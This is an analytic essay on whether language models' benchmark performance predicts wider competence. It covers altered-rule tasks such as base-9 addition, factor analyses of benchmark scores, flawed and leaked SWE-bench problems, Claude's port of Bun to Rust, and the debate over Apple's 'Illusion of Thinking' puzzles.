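People would make mistakes on some of the tasks too. One game-theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse). A person could understand the idea and still make a mistake while filling in eighteen numbers. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory writing task. Claude wrote and edited every example of psychological biases correctly, so the paper's claim that the failures appear in every model and domain is true only if one pools the tasks. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall figure for editing mostly reflects results in that domain.

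When the models judged examples of psychological biases, the right answer was a matter of opinion. Three psychologists voted on whether each of 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting displayed a given bias. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the majority about 41 percent of the time but was wrong on only 9 percent of the game-theory examples, where the answer follows from the definition. The higher rate for biases may partly reflect how hard it is to diagnose a stranger's bias from a paragraph.

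In a separate test that needed no outside judges, nine models wrote examples and counterexamples of each concept and later, in a new conversation, had to identify which of the items they had written fitted it. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 percent. Claude did slightly worse than a coin toss on game theory. OpenAI's o3-mini, a "reasoning model" trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contradicted itself in under 2 percent of cases. The o3-mini result counts against the view that self-contradiction is built into language models, although a model can be consistent and still wrong.

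The researchers also had models write questions related to ones they had answered correctly on the MMLU benchmark, answer them, and grade the answers. The models' grades were wrong about 31 percent of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. The paper treats this as a minimum for how often models misunderstand concepts. In its example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejects that answer when grading it. Claude could be misunderstanding cousinhood, or it could have miscounted generations, as people sometimes do. This kind of disagreement shows that a model has made an error, but not that it misunderstands the concept.

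Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that their findings invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Their main experiment supports the narrower claim that a correct definition from these models is poor evidence that they could apply the concept. An exam that mostly requires applying concepts might still be a good test. Companies have since replaced all seven models.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

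If a model has learned a general method, it should still perform well when a detail of the task changes. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the details of eleven tasks. Their simplest case was addition in other number bases. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so people carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and 1 + 2 + 6 makes nine again.

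To check that a model had not simply missed the change, Wu and colleagues asked it an easier question under the same altered rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got this right 90 percent of the time. The table gives its scores on some of the main tasks when the researchers told it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Usual score (%) | Altered score (%) |
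|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Mostly realistic premises | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Placing three objects by compass direction | Normal map | North and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning | Lowest string tuned down | 42.5 | 25.8 |

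GPT-4 had some ability under every altered rule, but much less than its usual scores suggest, as Brooks's warning predicts. The scoring makes some of the losses look larger. When the researchers turned the map upside down, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly only 9 percent of the time, but it placed 36 percent of the individual objects correctly.

People would probably be slower and less accurate at base 9 as well. Wu and colleagues expect that people could manage with enough time, and they invoke Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, but they did not test this. They did test whether worked examples helped GPT-4. Its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 percent with no examples to 88.4 percent with sixteen, and in base 8 it reached 99.9 percent, level with ordinary arithmetic. The researchers emphasised that a gap remained in base 9, but sixteen examples had removed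 about four-fifths of it, so a user could prevent much of the original failure by supplying examples.

Later models did better without that help. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on number problems in decimal and other bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in both versions. The problems differed from those Wu and colleagues had used, but changing the base no longer lowered these two models' scores. Anyone who had cited the base 9 results in 2023 as proof that language models could not learn arithmetic in general would have been wrong within two years.

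*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that a base-9 problem gives the model everything it needs from the start. A harder kind of "what if" question requires the model to infer a hidden fact first. Suppose a shopper buys three items at $10 each and pays $24 after a fixed discount. To work out what five items would have cost, the model has to deduce the $6 discount and subtract it from $50 to get $44. On school-level word problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1 percent when it only had to change a known quantity and 68.6 percent when it had to recover a hidden one. Llama 3.3 fell from 95.1 to 82.2 percent. Part of that fall is unsurprising, because the harder questions contain an extra step, which might lower a person's score too.

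Language models also still do worse when a task contradicts familiar facts. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained two small models and then gave them premises that conflicted with such facts. The larger model's score fell from 74.8 percent to 41.2, and the smaller one's from 64.2 to 36.0. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested newer models similarly, by altering values in databases so that the correct answer according to the table differed from the real-world one. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing when it only had to read out a single cell, but it lost 10 points on questions that required more reasoning and 19 on the hardest level. Stronger models lost fewer points, but they still lost some.

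The paper infers that models fall back on prior knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. Prior knowledge can also produce the same gap by inflating the score on the original table, where a model can sometimes answer correctly from memory even if it has misread the data. In both cases, a user who checks the model only on realistic data will overestimate how well it follows the table. But when a company asks about its own unpublished figures, the model has no familiar answer to fall back on.

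Some of the newer evidence is less systematic. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly worked out that a confusingly worded prompt was asking for 34,825 + 6,071, but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. A summary of its working mentioned Paris, as if the question had been about the capital of France. The paper acknowledges that this is a single data point but still takes it as further evidence that writing out steps fails to help with some kinds of reasoning, a conclusion that one wrong answer cannot support.

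### Proposed causes of uneven competence

One proposed cause is that models do best at whatever is most common in their training text. Results in different number bases are good evidence for this. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary arithmetic than bases 8 and 16, but programmers use 8 and 16 far more often. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 82 percent in base 8 and 63 percent in base 16, against 23 percent in base 9 and 38 percent in base 11. Each figure comes from 1,000 sums, so chance can't explain the difference. The guitar results are weaker evidence. GPT-4 did best on the most popular altered tuning, but when it worked step by step, it scored only slightly higher on that tuning than on a much rarer one, 25.8 percent against 24.2 percent.

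Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to memorisation. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, so a model could plausibly have seen most of them. For four-digit numbers there are 81 million, and GPT-4 still got 83 percent of those sums right in base 10. It can hardly have memorised them all, so it must have had some general procedure, but one that worked much better in base 10 than in other bases. In base 9 it got only 15 percent right. The researchers say that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also found that models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the altered ones, which one would not expect from Brooks's remark about extraordinarily narrow competence.

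Another suggestion is that a model often has the ability but uses it inconsistently, and that reasoning before it answers makes it more consistent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people know and believe. Reasoning models beat most of the others on most benchmarks, and their lead was largest on one that gives credit only if a model answers every question of a given type correctly. A model that is right nine times out of ten does badly under that rule. The paper offers greater consistency as a hypothesis, and some results don't fit it. Smaller models trained to imitate reasoning models did much worse on that benchmark than the other reasoning models, and the researchers could not explain why.

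Such comparisons usually involve models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are more closely matched, because the company built R1 by training V3's base model further in reasoning. In the tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, R1 contradicted itself in 2 percent of cases and V3 in 6 or 7 percent. But R1 made more mistakes than V3 when editing examples (52 percent against 36), and it more often misgraded answers to its own questions. Reasoning training seems to have made the model more consistent but not better at everything.

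Language models fail at long tasks partly because small error rates compound. If a model completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent and never repaired, it will complete 100 steps without error only 37 percent of the time. People who expect it to do as well on the whole task as on a single step will be badly wrong, even if the model's understanding stays the same throughout. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how checking can help. In one calculation, a system does 100 steps, checks the result of each, and retries up to twelve times when the check fails. Even if the check rejects half of all attempts, the system succeeds over 95 percent of the time, provided that no more than one in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. The check has to be this accurate because more retries don't help when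 it accepts a mistake.

Their experiments show how hard it can be for models to solve two problems at once. The researchers gave eight reasoning models, with between 1.5 billion and 120 billion parameters, pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. On average, the models solved both problems in 8.2 percent of first attempts. With up to 128 attempts (32 for the smallest model), they solved both in the same attempt at least once for 33.3 percent of the pairs. The format probably lowered these scores, because the two answers had to share the length limit that a single problem would have had, and the researchers did not use the conversation format in which companies normally train such models to respond.

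The prompt alone can change how competent a model seems. In another part of the study, four DeepSeek models solved the second problem of a pair 36.2 percent of the time when the prompt did not mention the first, and 57.2 percent of the time when it included an answer to the first, which was no help in solving the second. Liu and colleagues note that the prompts also differed in their instructions, so the extra answer may not have caused the improvement.

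Brooks attributes such failures to language models learning only how words go together, with no connection to the things the words refer to. He compares a robot controlled by a GPT model to someone who hears Klingon, the invented language of *Star Trek*, without ever having seen a Klingon. The failures in these experiments give his explanation little support. GPT-4 was bad at adding in base 9, which requires only rules for handling symbols and no contact with the physical world. GPT-4o and o1-mini later handled other bases, also without physical experience. A lack of such experience may still explain why a model is bad at moving a robot's arm, but testing this would require comparing models with and without it on physical tasks.

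## Where performance did predict wider ability

Two of the limits Brooks described in 2017 are specific enough to check. Image labellers could not answer questions about Frisbees, and no program could understand a page of code as well as a beginning student. A single language model can now do both. Inferring wider ability from performance, which Brooks warned against, does sometimes give the right answer, and scores from hundreds of models help to explain when.

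### The two markers of 2017

Brooks's Frisbee questions are a weak test of vision. A model can answer five of the six, such as how many people play at once, without a photograph, from what people have written about Frisbees. The sixth is whether today's weather is suitable, but the photograph only shows the weather on the day it was taken. The questions have also been online since 2017, so they are probably in the models' training text. Anyone who repeats the test should use a new photograph and unpublished questions.

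The evidence on code includes a program much longer than one page. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in a year, in a programming language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's language model Claude translated the whole program, 535,496 lines excluding comments, into Rust in eleven days in May 2026. Sumner wanted to prevent a common kind of bug. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun's programmers sometimes released it twice or forgot to. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

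Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 copies were running at once. Two minutes into the full run, they were interfering with one another's changes, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. None of the code in the finished first draft worked.

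The repairs relied on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks and are written in a third language, so they could run against either version of the program. Sumner adopted the Rust version once it passed every test on every platform. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. They may have needed longer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features in the meantime.

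Sumner has an interest in the comparison, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company was about to release. His claim that the new version works has some outside support. In July the software developer Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

No student could do this after a month, and on any practical reading Brooks's second marker has been met. But the port also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a check called "assert" always runs the instruction inside its brackets, but the similar Rust check is left out of the version that users receive, along with the instruction inside it. Claude copied one such line and broke a feature that reloads web pages. Claude also had a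 complete working original to follow and a million checks to catch its mistakes. Few programming jobs provide both, so the port is better evidence that models can read code than that they can decide what a program should do.

### One factor behind many scores

Two markers are a small sample. A more general objection to Brooks is that a language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people, with those who did well on one mental test tending to do well on the rest.

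To look for the pattern in models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In principal component analysis, they usually rescale the columns so that every benchmark varies by the same amount, and then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. When *K* benchmarks all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, its share of the total variance is

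(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

With four benchmarks, the share is 92.5 percent if their correlation is 0.9 and still 25 percent if they are unrelated, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks. Factor analysis is a related method meant to separate what the benchmarks have in common from what is peculiar to each.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed open models, not yet trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the sharing site Hugging Face and removed near-copies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took its scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Krakauer (2026),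 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores and used the models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, filled gaps in its table for *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by estimating each missing score from the five most similar cases.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Main factor's share of variance |
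|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

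In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in mental test scores, and the average correlation between tests is 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between the twelve tests they used on language models. If the scores followed a bell curve, a model at the 95th percentile on one test would on average be near the 88th on another and would have a 96 percent chance of being above average. For language models, these studies contradict the stronger reading of Brooks's warning, that a machine's abilities are not correlated at all.

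Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck, and models don't get tired. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, which a full human intelligence test would include. Ilić and Gignac had also expected the tests to form four groups, such as mathematics and reading, but that four-group model failed, and they settled on a general factor plus one for knowledge and reading together. A benchmark's subject is evidently not a reliable guide to which other benchmarks it will agree with. The two tests that agreed least, with a correlation of 0.35, were both short sets of elementary mathematics questions, while a test of common sense and a test of filling gaps in sentences had a correlation of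 0.95.

Ruan and colleagues went on to predict scores that they had left out of the calculation. They reduced each model's benchmark results to a few capability numbers, *S* (three components covered about 97 percent of the variance). They then assumed that a model's error rate *E* on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve, σ:

σ⁻¹(*E*) ≈ *β* · *S* + *α*

The constants *β* and *α* differ from task to task, and the researchers estimated them from weak models. They report that they could precisely predict GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models below the level of GPT-3.5, and that programming ability mattered most. In this case, a forecaster could correctly infer wider competence from performance on simpler tasks.

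### Why good models are good at most things

Part of the correlation between benchmark rankings comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Its data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. This isn't a problem for forecasting whether next year's models will improve at most things, but it matters more when choosing between two models released in the same month.

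Krakauer tried to allow for this by splitting the models into periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent for four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that models were starting to specialise, but says four models are too few to confirm it. Four models can also differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are.

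Another possible explanation is model size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When he included size in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and his model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the method of Ruan and colleagues did. Size can't fully explain the factor, because in Ilić and Gignac's data the general factor correlated at only 0.54 with the number of adjustable values in a model. And if size does improve nearly every ability, one good score still predicts others, since a model with a good score is probably large. Kearns's argument is a much stronger objection to treating the factor as a single mental faculty than to using it to forecast.

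Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once. The scores would look much the same in either world.

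There is some evidence for the contingent explanation. After Epoch AI set aside the main component, a weaker one remained, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and other work as agents, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 was among the bottom five. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this work did not make its models exceptionally good at mathematics. The high-scoring models also did relatively badly on VideoMME, a benchmark of questions about videos, so anyone who judged their vision by their work as agents would have expected too much.

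The two explanations predict different results on a task that no developer has worked on. A better model should also do better on that task if one deep ability is responsible, but it may not if developers have to work on each improvement separately. Epoch AI proposes to settle the question with an unusual benchmark that was not in any model's training data, but outsiders do not know what the training data contain. Existing benchmarks do not settle it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that even a fixed set of many tasks measures particular skills and not the flexibility to acquire new ones. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study found three factors and another found only one, partly because the benchmarks were not chosen to cover the full range of abilities.

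### Expert at one task, ordinary at the next

All these correlations measure whether models rank in the same order on different tasks. Brooks worried about whether a machine that matches a skilled person at one task also matches that person at others. An observer can rank models correctly and still misjudge their skill, as the example of three invented models shows. The figures are the percentage of jobs that each model, or an experienced programmer, completes properly.

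| | Fixing a bug | Reviewing a colleague's code | Planning a new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Model C | 95 | 60 | 40 |
| Experienced programmer | 90 | 85 | 85 |

C beats B at every task, and B beats A. Every correlation between two tasks is above 0.99, and the first principal component accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance. Yet C, which fixes bugs better than the programmer, gets most of its plans wrong. A manager who put C in charge of planning because it fixes bugs so well would be making the mistake Brooks described, even though they could cite the factor analysis in support. GPT-4 was similarly uneven, with near-perfect results at addition in base 10 and failures in base 9.

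Correlations don't show this because they depend only on how far each score is from the average for its task, relative to the spread of scores on that task. If all three models scored 10 points lower on planning, C would complete only 30 percent of the plans, but every correlation would stay the same.

The scores can still help predict how well C will plan if someone has tested earlier models on both tasks. Between A and B, each extra point in fixing bugs went with half a point in planning. C fixes 25 percent more of the bugs than B, so the trend predicts a planning score of 37.5, close to the true 40. This is a crude version of what Ruan and colleagues did for agents. The manager went wrong by basing the prediction of C's planning on a human programmer when A and B were available. If nobody has tested any model on a task, there is no such trend to use, and Brooks's warning applies in full.

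A single overall score has the same limitation. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in cleverness as going from 85 to 100. A higher score means that a model tends to do better on benchmarks, but it does not show which tasks the model can do at an expert's level.

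### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Even the score on a single task may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in twelve open-source software projects. A model receives the report and the code, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed program passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after expert engineers screened the problems, and AI companies widely used it to measure progress.

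OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In another case, the description covered one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

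OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for a model, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to all 500. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If those were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, so faulty tests may have caused most of their remaining failures.

Leaked answers distort the scores in the opposite direction. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash once did both from an identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting that the report left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled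 it from the project's release notes while working on the problem. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems, but that finding is too vague to be used to correct the scores.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1 percent. Reviewers found that some tests were too strict and others were so lax that they passed incomplete work.

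OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks overall are broken. If so, a model that passed every sound task would score about 70, and a model that scored 80.3 must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests could explain most of those passes, since in 9.4 percent of all tasks they were the fault that engineers named most often. The rest would require lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or memorization.

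With faults on this scale, a score of 80 percent does not reliably show that a model can do four-fifths of a programmer's repairs. The faults matter less when comparing models, because an impossible test lowers every model's score without changing their order. Leaks are a bigger problem for the factor studies. If bigger and newer models memorise more of the public internet, their scores on many public benchmarks will rise together even where their abilities do not, and factor analysis cannot separate memorisation from ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it was one of the benchmarks used to derive Epoch AI's main component.

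Claude is less likely to have relied on memory when porting Bun, because there was no Rust version for it to memorise. The port's tests were also imperfect, since a program with 19 new faults passed all of them.

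## Suitcase words

The fourth error on Brooks's list concerns words such as "learn" and "understand". Few people look up benchmark scores. They hear that a computer has learned to write software or can understand speech, and they take the verb to mean what it means for people. Brooks took the term "suitcase words" from Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field of AI and co-founded the MIT laboratory that Brooks later ran.

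### Minsky's suitcase

In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, a talk for the website Edge, Minsky (1998) urged people to find out how their minds are built. He said one obstacle is that most words for the mind, including "consciousness", "learning" and "memory", are "suitcase-like jumbles of different ideas". He guessed that "consciousness" covers 40 or 50 mechanisms in the brain. He was arguing against philosophers who hold that experience is a single thing without parts, and that science can therefore never explain it. Minsky thought it seemed inexplicable only because they were trying to explain dozens of processes at once.

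Minsky (2005), in *Part IV. Consciousness*, a draft chapter of his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, used a story to break "consciousness" into parts. A woman named Joan is halfway across a street, on her way to deliver a report, when she hears a car. She sprints to the other side, then remembers her injured knee and wonders what her friends would have thought of her if it had failed. Minsky lists 27 things that she did, such as recognising the sound, choosing between alternatives and imagining other people's thoughts, rather than asking how conscious she was. One of the 27 is reasoning, which he describes as making "various kinds of inferences", so that item could be broken down too.

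Minsky warned that strict definitions of these vague words "can make things worse" until people are sure that the ideas behind the definitions are right. He wanted researchers to design machines that could do the things on the list. In the Edge talk, he said they should put the old suitcase ideas aside and work out what makes human thought so resourceful, since people who fail at something one way usually find another.

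Minsky, who hoped to build thinking machines, used the idea of suitcase words against people who called the mind inexplicable, while Brooks uses it against people who expect too much of machines. Both rely on the observation that if "learning" covers many separate abilities, a machine may have some of them without the others.

### How a word misleads

Brooks describes how claims about AI become exaggerated between the laboratory and the newspaper. Researchers get a program to do one narrow thing that counts as, say, reading. They can accurately claim only "an instance" of reading, but their institution's press office, eager to claim progress, drops that qualification. Newspapers then run headlines about a machine that reads, and the public assumes it can do everything else that a person who reads can do.

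Brooks listed 22 verbs that researchers had applied to machines, including "anticipate", "plan", "reason", "understand" and "walk". For all of them, he wrote, machines were "totally unlike humans in their capabilities". The list is uneven, because it also includes "beat", and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in the full sense of the word, since winning at Go depends only on the result. Another verb on the list, "hallucinate", later became the usual word for a language model's invented facts. It misleads in a different way, because a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, whereas a language model produces an invented court case by the same process as a real one.

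Drew McDermott had complained about the vocabulary of AI four decades earlier. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) criticized the names that programmers give to parts of their programs, which he called "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he has to prove. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see if he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. McDermott thought such names mislead the researchers who choose them most of all, whereas in Brooks's account they harm readers, even if the researchers are careful.

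Mitchell found the same habit in the names of benchmarks. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on tests with names such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and according to one headline, computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only limited versions of the skills in their names, and programs could pass many of them by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. She also quotes an IBM executive who said, without qualification, that the company's Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds.

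Neither Brooks nor Mitchell measured how much the words contribute to people's expectations of a program. An experimenter could describe the same result to two groups, telling one that a program "learned" to sort X-rays and the other that engineers "adjusted" it until it sorted them correctly. Both groups would then be asked what else the program could do. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the word from that of the performance, since people might expect just as much after watching the program work.

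McDermott also allows that a researcher could justify using the word, since he says that the name begs the question "until proven innocent". Brooks similarly thought that people would eventually, and justifiably, apply words like "thinking" to some AI systems, but he expected the press to overgeneralise when that happened.

### Learning

Brooks points out that learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning the tune of a new song, and that learning to program is different from learning one's way around a city. Machine learning in 2017 did not resemble any of these. For each new domain, engineers had to assemble special training data, write special code to process it, and design a suitable learning structure. Brooks wrote that people soak up a new domain like a sponge, "without having to be surgically altered or purpose built".

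Language models have removed most of that contrast for work with text. Engineers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, repeating this a huge number of times. Because the collection includes recipes, contracts, letters and computer programs, the same learning structure and body of data serve for all of them.

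A user can then show the finished model a new task by putting examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a shop sorts its emails by a private code, in which "heron" means a complaint about delivery and "otter" a complaint about quality. If the user pastes in six emails with their code words and a seventh without one, a good model will usually supply the right word, even though its pretraining text cannot have contained the code. The numbers inside the model don't change, and the examples are just part of the text that it continues. Sixteen worked examples improved GPT-4's addition in base 9 in the same way, without anyone having to write code or build a new network for the task.

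Brooks was writing about "today's" machine learning, and his description was accurate when he wrote it. But anyone who took the need for custom engineering as a lasting reason to expect slow progress was wrong within a few years. Companies still do some of this custom work, such as gathering special data for skills they want their models to have, and a robot can't learn to use chopsticks from six examples in a prompt.

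In-context learning also ends with the conversation. If an office worker corrects a new colleague, the colleague will probably still remember days later, and after a year will have picked up a great deal that nobody wrote down. If the worker corrects a language model, the correction exists only in the text of that conversation, and the next conversation starts from the same fixed numbers. Developers work around this by having the model write notes and inserting them into later prompts. They can also train the model further on new material, which is closer to the surgery in Brooks's comparison and can damage skills the model already had. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and it is a large part of what people mean when they say that an employee has learned a job.

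Mitchell proposed a different test in 2021. She wrote that if a machine has learned something in the human sense, it should be able to use it in different contexts, and she described this kind of transfer as an open problem. Language models can now often transfer what they have learned, but their trouble with altered versions of familiar tasks shows that they don't do it reliably.

Brooks also wrote that AlphaGo and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, "had no idea what a game actually was" and could not have adapted to a small change in the rules, as a good human player can. He was right about both programs. AlphaGo's network, for example, could only take in a board of 19 by 19 lines. In December 2017, three months after the essay, Google's DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi,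 so engineers no longer had to devise a structure for each game. But AlphaZero still had to train from scratch on every game, so a new rule could still require a new training run.

A language model can pick up a new rule from a single sentence, though GPT-4 was often much less accurate when a rule was changed. A chess master who has memorised hundreds of openings will also play worse if two pieces swap places at the start. People and machines differ here in degree, and Brooks gave no figures for either.

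### Reasoning and *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025 several companies were selling reasoning models, and they and many researchers called the long workings these models write "thinking". In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published that June, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) questioned how far the words "reasoning" and "thinking" applied. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger without changing the rules.

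| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
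| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement |

Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to almost nothing once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, yet failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help, though they then only had to follow it. As the puzzles approached the critical size, the models also began to write out less reasoning, despite having plenty of room left. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

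In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen says the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but the Apple team had counted every failure to solve them as a failure of the model. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that the models were cutting long answers short. One had written that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

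Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and the Apple team dropped them from a revised version of the paper. His argument about length is much weaker, even on his own corrected figures. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and proposed that the models were stopping early because they misjudged how much room they had. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40, and stopping early to save space would not explain an error there.

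The request for a program was also a different test. The standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce it from memory. To write the program, a model has to produce the right method, but to list the moves it has to apply that method hundreds of times without a mistake. People call both "reasoning" in everyday speech, and each side treated its preferred task as the one that counted.

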